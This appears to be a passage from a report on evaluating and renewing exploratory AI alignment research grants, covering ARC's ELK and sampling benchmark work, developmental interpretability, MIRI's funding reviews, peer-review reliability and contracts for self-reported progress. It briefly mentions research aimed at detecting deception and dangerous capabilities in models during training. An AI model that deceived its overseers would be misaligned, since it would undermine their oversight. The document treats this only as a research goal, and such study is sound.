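The contest also gave ARC some information about how thoroughly it had searched for approaches. Most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This might mean that ARC had found most of the natural ideas. But the 197 proposals were far from independent, because the entrants had all read the same report, which taught them how to think about the problem, and ARC had told them it doubted better training data would be enough.

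ARC also judged the contest, so a funder could not have treated the number of prizes as an outside assessment of the agenda. A proposal won a prize if ARC decided that the counterexample to it relied on a substantial new assumption, and an honorable mention if the counterexample relied on something almost always true. ARC acknowledged many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

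In the original report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. This forecast has a date, but it would make a poor continuation milestone. A good team would probably learn something about why a problem is hard even if it could never solve it, so meeting the milestone would hardly change the funder's estimate.

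EleutherAI, a separate research group, took up ARC's problem without a solution from ARC to build on. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem as apparently capturing a core difficulty in alignment. This interest is evidence that ARC had posed a good problem, but only slight evidence that ARC's approach could solve it.

### What ARC's theory has produced since

ARC next tried to detect when a model does well for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will really stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will make it look that way. This requires some account of why the model makes its usual predictions. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it was always somewhat fuzzy when a model had been explained well enough. ARC tried to make this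 concrete by choosing two tasks for its explanations: detecting such anomalies and estimating the probability of very rare outputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation previously had no particular benchmark for judging its methods, and sets a more precise test. ARC now aims to estimate a neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would in the same computing time.

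Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent things happen, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18), and finding one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's general conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every type of network, some method achieves the same accuracy in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure, given a short explanation of that structure.

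The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network. Checking for loopholes like this is a good way to test a definition, and the repaired version passes that check. The principle is still partly informal, because it requires the method to be "mechanistic" and ARC has no formal definition of that term. It means roughly that the method never relies on unexamined inputs resembling examined ones.

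The new benchmark has already led to a theorem. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for simple networks with random weights. To reach an error of ε in a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², at least for wide networks and a certain range of ε. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC published the basic algorithm in 2022 but says it found the crucial details only because it set out to beat sampling.

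The result is good evidence that the team can solve hard, precise problems, but weaker evidence that ARC's wider agenda will work. The method depends on the weights being random, and any useful model is trained. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much more difficult. If the agenda is unworkable, the most likely reason is that nobody can find usable explanations of trained networks, and ARC could still have proved this theorem in that case.

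In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Michael Winer suggests a better test, which is whether ARC can find good toy examples of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Finding good ones would be "a huge win", and continued failure "a huge red flag". A funder could turn this into a milestone by adding a date and agreeing on what counts as non-trivial. Winer also says that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection, ARC's follow-up to ELK, into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set that work aside for now.

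### Developmental interpretability

Other researchers have tried to make progress checkable with experiments. Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) that much of this structure forms in phase transitions, or relatively sudden changes, and that researchers could understand a finished network by following these transitions one at a time. Their proposal drew on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning founded by Sumio Watanabe. They hoped people could eventually spot deception or dangerous capabilities as they formed, and stop the training.

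*Towards Developmental Interpretability* also lists four ways in which the agenda could fail:

- Phase transitions are too infrequent, so most of the important structure forms gradually.
- They are too frequent, happening almost constantly with no good way to tell which ones matter.
- They are too large, with each one involving most of the network.
- They are too isolated, so understanding them one by one never adds up to an understanding of the whole.

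The founders planned six months of "sanity checks". They would finish analysing phase transitions in a well-known toy model, do the same for induction heads (parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern), and then study a range of networks whose final structure was already understood. For each of these networks, they would detect the transitions during training, examine the network at each transition, and compare what they found with the finished structure. They expected to know by the end of the six months whether the agenda "has legs".

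This is much more useful to a funder than a general promise of progress, because an experiment could show that the agenda is failing in one of these ways. It mainly lacks thresholds. The founders did not say what share of known structures would have to form in transitions, so a sympathetic reader might accept 30% and a sceptic might demand 80%.

The early results were encouraging. The agenda's paper list, *Developmental Interpretability*, includes an October 2023 study of phase transitions in a toy model. In February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues reported that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerges in discrete stages in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their paper later appeared in a machine-learning journal. Also in February 2024, Furman and Lau published work on estimating one of the theory's main quantities, a measure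 of model complexity, in larger networks.

These results are only modest evidence against the worry that transitions are too infrequent. The toy model and induction heads were the two main examples that inspired the agenda, and researchers already knew that sudden changes occurred in both. The founders were right to call these sanity checks, since success was likely and failure would have been alarming. The third part of the plan was a better test because it covered networks that had not inspired the idea. A prediction about a whole trained network would settle the worry that transitions are too isolated, if it were derived from the network's transitions and correct where simpler methods are wrong.

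The list of failures also omits the risk that phase transitions are common, small and well connected, but singular learning theory doesn't explain them. The theory describes an idealised learner that considers all possible settings of the network's weights, whereas real training follows one path through them. The founders conjectured that the transitions in the idealised learner and in real training were mostly the same, and made testing this a priority. In a later review, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called this link one of two key pieces missing from the theory, along with an account of what makes neural networks special compared with other models.

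The field has grown, and *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an outside survey of safety research, estimates that it has the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers. The entry still lists early detection of deception and dangerous capabilities as a goal. The growth shows that the agenda can attract researchers and money, but many agendas can do that for a few years before anyone knows whether they work.

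### Which test to run first

An agenda often depends on several steps that must all succeed. Suppose the theory of agents needs two more. Checking whether its definition fits a trained network would take two months and fail 60% of the time. Proving the main theorem would take six months and fail 20% of the time. If the researchers stop at the first failure, the expected amount of work is

definition first: 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.4 months

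theorem first: 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 months

The chance that both steps succeed is 32% in either order. At £200,000 a year, starting with the definition saves about £53,000 on average.

The rule is to divide each step's probability of failure by the time it takes and start with the highest result. Here, the definition scores 0.30 per month and the theorem 0.03. The rule also works for longer lists, because swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't affect the expected time spent on the others. Engineers have long ordered inspection tests in a similar way. Steinhardt applied the idea to research, arguing that people should start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and finished a project about every four months afterwards, though other changes also helped.

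The order also affects what the funder knows at an early gate. If the definition passes its check after two months, the chance of completing both steps rises from 32% to 80%. If the researchers begin with the theorem and prove it after six months, the chance rises only to 40%, even though they would have an impressive result to show.

The calculation assumes that the researchers discover a failure only at the end of a step. When they could discover it at any time, Steinhardt recommends ranking steps by −ln(probability of success) / time instead. The two rules usually agree, but they differ in one of Steinhardt's examples, where an easy task takes half an hour and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The first rule puts the easy task first, while the second narrowly favors the hard one. The estimates are usually too rough for such a small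 difference to matter much.

Researchers can often do better by looking for a quick check on a step before attempting it. They might spend two weeks trying the definition on a tiny network, or looking for a counterexample to the theorem. Steinhardt recommends doing this for every risky part of a project before carrying out any part in full.

Researchers can't always choose the order in which they tackle problems. ARC may need its methods for random networks before it can do much with trained ones. But it can try a small version of the harder problem early, and in 2025 it began working on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It reported substantial progress but not a full solution. A funder who wants to know whether the larger agenda is workable would learn more from work on that problem than from another theorem about random networks.

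### What AI has changed

Until recently, proving a difficult theorem was good evidence that a team had rare ability. As of late 2026, it is weaker evidence, because AI can produce some of these proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two open Erdős problems for roughly $10,000 each, which is less than a month's funding for the two researchers in the example.

Better scores have also become easier to get. Anthropic's agents needed only five days to come close to the top score on their version of the weak-supervision problem. So a grantee who improves a standard measure by a few points may have produced mostly what the funder could have bought elsewhere.

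Proofs can still be useful milestones when AI makes them easier to produce. A team may fail to prove a lemma because it is false or because it is too hard for them, and AI mainly reduces the second kind of failure. Suppose the lemma is true 90% of the time if the agenda is workable and 40% of the time if it isn't, and the team can prove two-thirds of true lemmas. If the agenda initially has a 20% chance of being workable, a proof raises that to 36% and a failure lowers it to 12%. Now suppose AI lets the team prove every true lemma. A proof still raises the probability to 36%, but a failure lowers it to 4%, because the lemma must be false.

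A good theoretical milestone is a statement whose truth is in doubt and depends on whether the agenda is workable. If everyone already expects the statement to be true, and the only question is whether the team can prove it, the milestone has lost most of its value. The number of theorems in a progress report is now an even weaker measure of progress, since an AI system can derive consequences from a bad definition as easily as from a good one.

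AI can also change which step should come first. If AI cuts the proof in the earlier example from six months to two weeks, and the chance of failure stays at 20%, the proof's score rises from 0.03 to 0.4 per month. The proof should then come before the two-month check of the definition, which scores 0.30.

Deciding what to prove or measure remains hard to automate. Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, but someone had to define it first. Winer describes a similar division at ARC, where outside academics could each take one well-specified estimation problem, while ideas about what counts as structure in a network are still "half-baked". AI is not yet much help in judging such choices, since the best model Baig and colleagues tested did worse than researchers at comparing proposals.

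A team's choice of question and definition is now better evidence of its ability than the proofs that follow. A funder can assess that choice by asking which definitions the team rejected and why. ARC, for example, could answer that the first version of its sampling principle allowed the explanation to contain the answer, and show how it fixed this. A team that has only had one definition, and has never found a case that the definition handles badly, probably hasn't tested it very hard.

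## Expert review as the trigger for renewal

A grantmaker who can't tell whether a team has chosen a good definition can ask an expert. This helps as long as the answer depends more on the research than on which expert the grantmaker asks. The best-documented case in alignment is a series of four grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) between 2016 and 2020.

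### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent several years mainly explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, most of it on a highly theoretical agenda called Agent Foundations. By 2016 its budget was about $2 million a year. The funder was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

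Few people outside MIRI knew the subject well enough to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy designed an unusually thorough review. It asked MIRI to choose five especially noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, favoring work by newer staff because a larger grant would mostly pay for new people. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own.

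Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them reviewed each of the first four results. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", had no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. At the end, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

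The reviewers considered most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper was an exception, and another received very mixed reviews. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, and agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

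The funder called its view of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought versions of the agenda could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The funder suggested his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the problem. It might also reflect selection, since people who find a subject unpromising rarely spend years on it.

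### What MIRI predicted

MIRI predicted before the review that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. Its executive director, Nate Soares, gave one of the papers an 8% chance of seeming good to outside reviewers on its own, and another a 20% chance.

If MIRI was right, reviewers were almost as likely to give a bad review to a workable agenda as to an unworkable one. Suppose they give bad reviews to 90% of workable agendas and 95% of unworkable ones. A bad review then lowers the probability that an agenda is workable from 20% to only 19%, while a good one raises it to 33%.

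However, a team that had produced nothing of value would also have reason to make the same prediction. A funder that accepted it without question could never count a bad review against anyone. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the review, apart from the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

Soares later explained in more detail that the two papers he expected to do badly contained fairly easy proofs, one of which took less than a week. He said MIRI valued the papers because they showed two natural approaches to logical uncertainty that were hard to reconcile, and separating the two had helped lead to logical induction. He thought the reviewers had mostly judged how difficult the proofs were, when the impressive step was working out what to prove.

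This is plausible, but reviewers can't easily check in retrospect how hard an idea was to find. Soares also blamed himself for poor communication. Partway through the review, Dewey wrote a summary of what he had learned, which revealed many misunderstandings on both sides. Adding a summary like this to the first week of any review of conceptual work would take little effort and would be useful, because a reviewer who has misunderstood the agenda can't provide much evidence about it.

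A critic of MIRI argued that a more sympathetic review was difficult to imagine, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If 100 hours were not enough to convince Dewey, the critic suggested, the simplest explanation might be that the research wasn't very good.

### A smaller grant with conditions

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and gave it $500,000. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and thought MIRI's new machine-learning agenda might turn out better. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and to compensate staff for the time they had spent on the review.

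Most of these reasons would have applied even if the Agent Foundations agenda had no chance of success. This is a good example of separating an agenda from the people pursuing it, but the separation also made the grant difficult to size. The funder thought it could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one it felt would best signal its attitude.

It also wrote down what would happen next. There was a "strong chance" that it would renew the grant after a year, because a year was too short to settle most of its questions and MIRI needed to plan. After two years, it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth. To renew at that point, it would likely need to see at least one of the following:

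- a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the agent foundations research was relevant
- impressive results from the machine-learning agenda
- new positive impact of some other kind.

If a year without visible results is weak evidence about the agenda, it makes sense to renew almost automatically after one year and review the grant more closely after two. The conditions are less useful as milestones for continuation, because the funder didn't say who would have to find the results impressive, and an active organisation could probably meet the third condition in some way however its research went.

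### One very positive review

In October 2017, well before the two-year reassessment was due, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to what it had rejected in 2016. Open Philanthropy said it renewed and increased the grant sooner than expected largely because of a very positive review of logical induction.

Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. MIRI found an algorithm that meets this standard and showed that many other desirable properties follow from the standard. For example, the algorithm learns to recognise patterns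 in which statements are true long before it can prove them. It is far too slow for practical use.

The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding, as did at least one of the funder's close advisors. The funder had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research's value, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

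Its second reason for the increase was that it had since made several other grants in AI safety and worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. This is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about MIRI.

### A sound update or a search for a favorable judge

There is a good case that the funder was right to change its mind. No outside expert had reviewed logical induction in 2016, so the new review covered work that the original process had partly missed. If MIRI was right that reviewers were hard to impress, one favorable review was more informative than several unfavorable ones. The funder also said that it wouldn't normally make such a grant based on one review alone, and that this one mattered because of MIRI's other strengths.

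The funder could also justify renewal while thinking that the agenda would probably fail. Suppose a breakthrough would be worth $1 billion and a workable agenda produces one at a rate of 0.1 per year. If the grant costs $1.25 million a year, it is worth renewing when the probability that the agenda is workable exceeds 1.25%. A review that doubles the odds can raise that probability from 1% to about 2% and change the decision, even if most advisors remain doubtful. The weakness of this argument is that it would justify renewing almost any agenda with one distinguished supporter, as long as the funder assumes a large enough payoff.

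The less charitable interpretation is that the funder consulted experts until one of them liked the work. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 30% chance of being very impressed if an agenda is workable and a 10% chance if it isn't. What the funder should conclude from one very positive review depends on how many people it asked:

| What the funder did | Probability that the agenda is workable, starting from 20% |
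|---|---|
| Chose one reviewer in advance, who was impressed | 43% |
| Asked ten and knows only that at least one was impressed | 27% |
| Asked ten, of whom exactly one was impressed | 7% |

So the same review can be strong evidence for the agenda or part of a set of reviews that counts against it. The calculation assumes that the ten reviewers judge independently and look at the same work, which was not true for MIRI. Most of the earlier reviewers had read different papers, and few people could have met all the funder's criteria. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to MIRI's case.

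The review also answered only one of the two questions from 2016, the technical quality of MIRI's work, which the funder had found difficult to evaluate. The other question was relevance, since excellent mathematics does not necessarily make AI safer. A stronger case for relevance was the first condition for renewal, and relevance was also the point on which the advisors had agreed most strongly in 2016.

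The review was a good reason to keep funding MIRI, and probably to pay for two or three more opinions on the same result. It was a weaker reason to commit three years of funding, which took the grant well past the planned reassessment in 2018.

### Later grants and a lost bet

In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and had set the amount by combining the judgements of its committee for effective altruism support. It gave the same explanation for a grant of $7,703,750 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). The four grants came to about $14.6 million.

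A committee can reduce the influence of one person's enthusiasm or one favorable review. But the published explanations for 2019 and 2020 mentioned no new result and no condition for the next renewal. The 2020 grant was more than 15 times the size of the 2016 one, and the explanations gave readers very little information about how much of that increase came from evidence about the research. MIRI later gave up on one of its research directions.

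The critic who thought the 2016 review had been fair also bet Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from AI, $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review of MIRI would not be more favorable. Shulman won and asked for the money to go to MIRI. The critic took the loss as a sign that MIRI was doing better than expected. But the bet was about the funder's opinion, so its outcome is no better evidence about the research than that opinion is.

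### How often reviewers agree

Medical research has many more qualified reviewers than alignment does, and they still disagree a great deal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They compared 43 reviewers' scores and written critiques of the same 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

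Discussion made reviewers' agreement look better than it was. In slides about the same project, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded one another, but another panel would have reached different conclusions. A consensus at the end of a day-long meeting, like the one about MIRI, is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who haven't talked.

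*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) cites a team member's account that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers converted the number of weaknesses into a score differently. A funder should be able to reduce this source of disagreement fairly easily by asking reviewers to list the weaknesses and deciding for itself how much each one matters.

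Agreement was also low when 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, even though half of the proposals were unfunded. A more varied set might be expected to improve agreement, because proposals are harder to rank when all of them are fairly good.

Funders can also average more opinions. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, the reliability of an average of k reviewers is

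k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, list earlier estimates of r, including 0.17 to 0.37 at the American National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. The formula gives the following results:

| Number of reviewers | r = 0.17 | r = 0.26 | r = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
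| 4 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.75 as good, and reaching it would take between 6 and 15 reviewers. Three of MIRI's papers had four reviewers each, two advisors and two outsiders. The 2017 review added one opinion about one result.

Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who were persistently out of line, so replacing them would change little. The applications accounted for 24.1%, and 55.2% remained unexplained. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The team expects clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help only a little.

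Reviewers may agree more easily on which projects to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and expertise made almost no difference to agreement. This gap exists partly because the range of unfundable scores was about three times as wide as the fundable range, so two reviewers could differ by a whole point and still both reject an application. Even so, a funder may get more consistent answers from experts by asking whether to end a grant than by asking whether to enlarge it.

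### Whether the reviewers are right

Reviewers' average judgment can be right or wrong whether or not they agree with each other. In 2015, Li and Agha tested whether better review scores predicted more publications, citations and patents for 137,215 NIH grants. All of the grants were funded between 1980 and 2008, and 44% were renewals. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reprints their paper with notes.

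Better review scores predicted better results, even among applicants with similar publication records, experience, past grants and institutions. A score that was worse by one standard deviation, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%, and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. The scores therefore contained information that the funder couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs, especially about the most influential work.

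But the predictions were of little use for judging a single grant. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation across grants was 574. In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants in these data that had percentile scores of 20 or better, and concluded that the scores distinguished poorly between more and less productive projects in that range, which includes most of the applications the NIH now funds.

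The two analyses are compatible. A weak relationship can be clear in a sample of a hundred thousand grants, and a funder that follows the scores across a large portfolio will do somewhat better than one that ignores them. The scores are much less helpful for deciding a single renewal. Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show how the rejected projects would have done.

Li and Agha found an exception to the usual pattern among the about 1% of grants that the NIH funded despite scores worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out. In this group, worse scores went with more citations, which suggests that programme officers had good reasons for overruling the reviewers. ARPA-E, the American agency for high-risk energy research, gives its programme directors similar freedom.

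Expert review can also penalize new ideas. In a grant competition at a research university, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. Since the assignment was random, the second effect can't have come from experts receiving worse proposals. A funder should therefore expect the nearest experts to be somewhat harsh about an unfamiliar alignment agenda, and should compare their scores for it with their scores for similar work.

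All these studies are about medicine or science in general, where researchers can at least count citations afterwards. Citations would be a poor measure of MIRI's success, because other theorists might cite a definition for years without anyone learning whether it helps make AI safe.

### Experts and AI models on alignment proposals

The closest test in alignment is TASTE, in which AI safety researchers at first agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and had reported strong confidence about after discussion. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

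Filtering for large differences in score helped considerably. When the same researcher was confident and saw a gap of at least two points, agreement with other researchers was 83% for proposals that answered the same question (from only 19 comparisons) and 79% for proposals that answered different ones. A funder can apply the same filter by asking reviewers how confident they are and ignoring small differences in score.

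The researchers also had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, according to a calculation by a reader of the post by Baig and colleagues. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, about 600 times as long. More time should reduce some disagreements, since Baig and colleagues found that people sometimes disagreed only because one of them had misread the text. Other disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and more reading may not resolve those.

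AI models would be a cheap alternative to expert reviewers if their judgement were good enough. The best model in the test, Claude Fable 5, did worse than the researchers, and its agreement with the experts' choices fell from 60% to 48% when it used less computing effort. Most of the other models scored close to chance, including some of the best at general tasks. Reversing the order of the two proposals also shifted some models' choices by up to 25 percentage points. Small differences between models mean little, because with only 92 pairs each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

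The test may also understate what models can do. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs that answered different questions. On pairs that answered the same question, models tended to favor the proposal that followed the question more closely, despite instructions not to. They did better when the researchers removed the question. The test also treats the experts' opinions as the right answers, so a model that noticed something they had missed would lose points.

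AI does much better when the research problem is fixed and experiments can show who is right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks that required them to design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, and it cost about one-thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

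For now, a funder would therefore do better to ask an AI model to test a claim than to ask for its opinion of a research agenda. If the two researchers in the running example say their theory of agents applies to small neural networks, a model could design and run a check in a few days. An expert reviewer could then focus on whether the theory would matter if it were true.

### Grantmakers' forecasts

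Grantmakers have to interpret the reviews, so their judgement matters too. Open Philanthropy's staff could record predictions when they recommended a grant, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would hire staff in two more countries. They usually scored these predictions when the grant came up for renewal. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 of 2,850 predictions that staff had scored as true or false by March 2022.

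The staff were generally well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. The exception was their eight predictions above 90%, only slightly more than half of which came true. Even this small sample is worth noting, because someone who wants a grant approved has a reason to write down 95% instead of 75%.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not very informative. The Brier score measures both by averaging the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. Their forecasts did not distinguish very well between events that happened and events that didn't, so their "resolution" was low, at 0.037 out of a maximum of 0.25.

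A well-calibrated forecaster who only ever said 31% or 69% would have about the same resolution. Since about half of the predicted events happened, a 69% forecast would multiply the odds by 2.2. That is about as informative as the lemma in the earlier example, where success doubled the odds.

Staff produced most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they might do better with more effort. But the same people usually made and scored the predictions, and they could have resolved doubtful cases in their own favor. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Many of the predictions were also about practical matters such as hiring, so they are weak evidence of whether the same staff could predict how a conceptual agenda will turn out. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, similarly scored 198 forecasts about its own grants. It called its score "reasonable" but found that it still had a lot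 of work to do before the forecasts were really useful.

One of Prieto's examples would be particularly useful for exploratory grants. An investigator predicted a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. A prediction like this turns an expert review into a milestone for continuing the grant, and the funder chooses the judge and date before seeing the results. The funder can also write down how likely the same verdict would be if the agenda were not workable, which gives the review a likelihood ratio.

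In 2016, the funder could have named three researchers to read MIRI's work on logical induction once it was written up, and asked each of them separately about its quality and its relevance to safety. The enthusiastic review in 2017 would then have been much easier to interpret. One very positive answer out of three would still have been open to argument, but everyone would have known the other two answers.

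## When only the researcher can see the progress

Reviewers can judge only the work that researchers show them. Suppose a year into the example grant, one of the two researchers finds a way round the main obstacle. Nobody else could confirm this without weeks of work, so the funder will hear about it only if the researchers report it. They could also invent a finding to win a renewal. Or they could hold back a real one, to have something to show at the next gate or because the funder will expect faster results once it knows.

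People in other fields misreport their progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, cites a survey in which 19.8% of life-science faculty said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Those delays may have had nothing to do with funders, so they show only that researchers often hold results back.

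Economists have studied what a funder should promise in this situation. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about what researchers know and what researchers gain from continued funding.

### A soft deadline, then probation

In Green and Taylor's model, a project needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. The first is worth nothing by itself and only the researcher sees it, while the second completes the project and is visible to everyone. The funder and the researcher both know from the start that the project can work, but the researcher can secretly spend the money on something else. If the researcher couldn't divert the money, the funder would never end the grant.

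A single deadline for the finished project works badly. Suppose the project needs two breakthroughs, each of which takes a year of work on average. A researcher who has made neither has a 9% chance of making both in time with six months left, but only a 0.3% chance with one month left. The benefit of working on something else shrinks much more slowly as the deadline approaches, so at some point a researcher who still has neither breakthrough gives up on the project. The funder could end the grant at that point for anyone who reports no progress, but then everyone would report progress, whether or not they had made any.

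The best contract instead guarantees funding until a soft deadline and requires no reports before then. If the researcher reports the first breakthrough at the soft deadline, they get a fixed and fairly short period to finish, after which funding ends. If they report no breakthrough, they go on probation, during which the funder may end the grant at random, with the same probability at every moment. A breakthrough reported during probation earns the same fixed period.

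Researchers have a reason to tell the truth because the fixed period is exactly as long as probation would last on average without progress, so someone who only wants the money gains nothing by lying. A researcher who has made the first breakthrough prefers the fixed period because it offers a good chance of finishing in time and collecting a reward, whereas probation could end at any time.

The lengths depend on the yearly cost c, the value V of the finished project, the rate r at which breakthroughs arrive, and the yearly benefit b that researchers would get from diverting the money. If x is r times the length of the fixed period and y is r times the length of the guaranteed funding, Green and Taylor's solution implies

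(x + 2)·e^(−x) = (rV − 2c) / (rV − c)

(y + 1)·e^(−y) = b(x + 2) / (rV − 2c)

In the running example, c is £200,000. If r is 1 and b is £100,000, the terms are:

| Value of the finished project | Guaranteed funding | Fixed period after reported progress | Monthly chance of ending on probation | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 1.4 years | 19 months | 5% | 76% |
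| £3 million | 3.6 years | 15 months | 6% | 95% |
| £10 million | 5.2 years | 14 months | 7% | 99% |

A more valuable project deserves much longer guaranteed funding but a slightly shorter final period. The success rates are high because the model assumes the project can work, and nobody knows whether that is true of a project on an exploratory grant.

For a £1 million project, the two researchers' terms would resemble two ordinary grants. They would get about 18 months of guaranteed funding. If they then said they had found a way round the obstacle, they would get about 18 more months to complete the theory. Otherwise they would continue from month to month, with a 5% chance each month that the funding would stop. They would also receive a reward for finishing, starting at about £495,000 and falling by £100,000 a year until the soft deadline.

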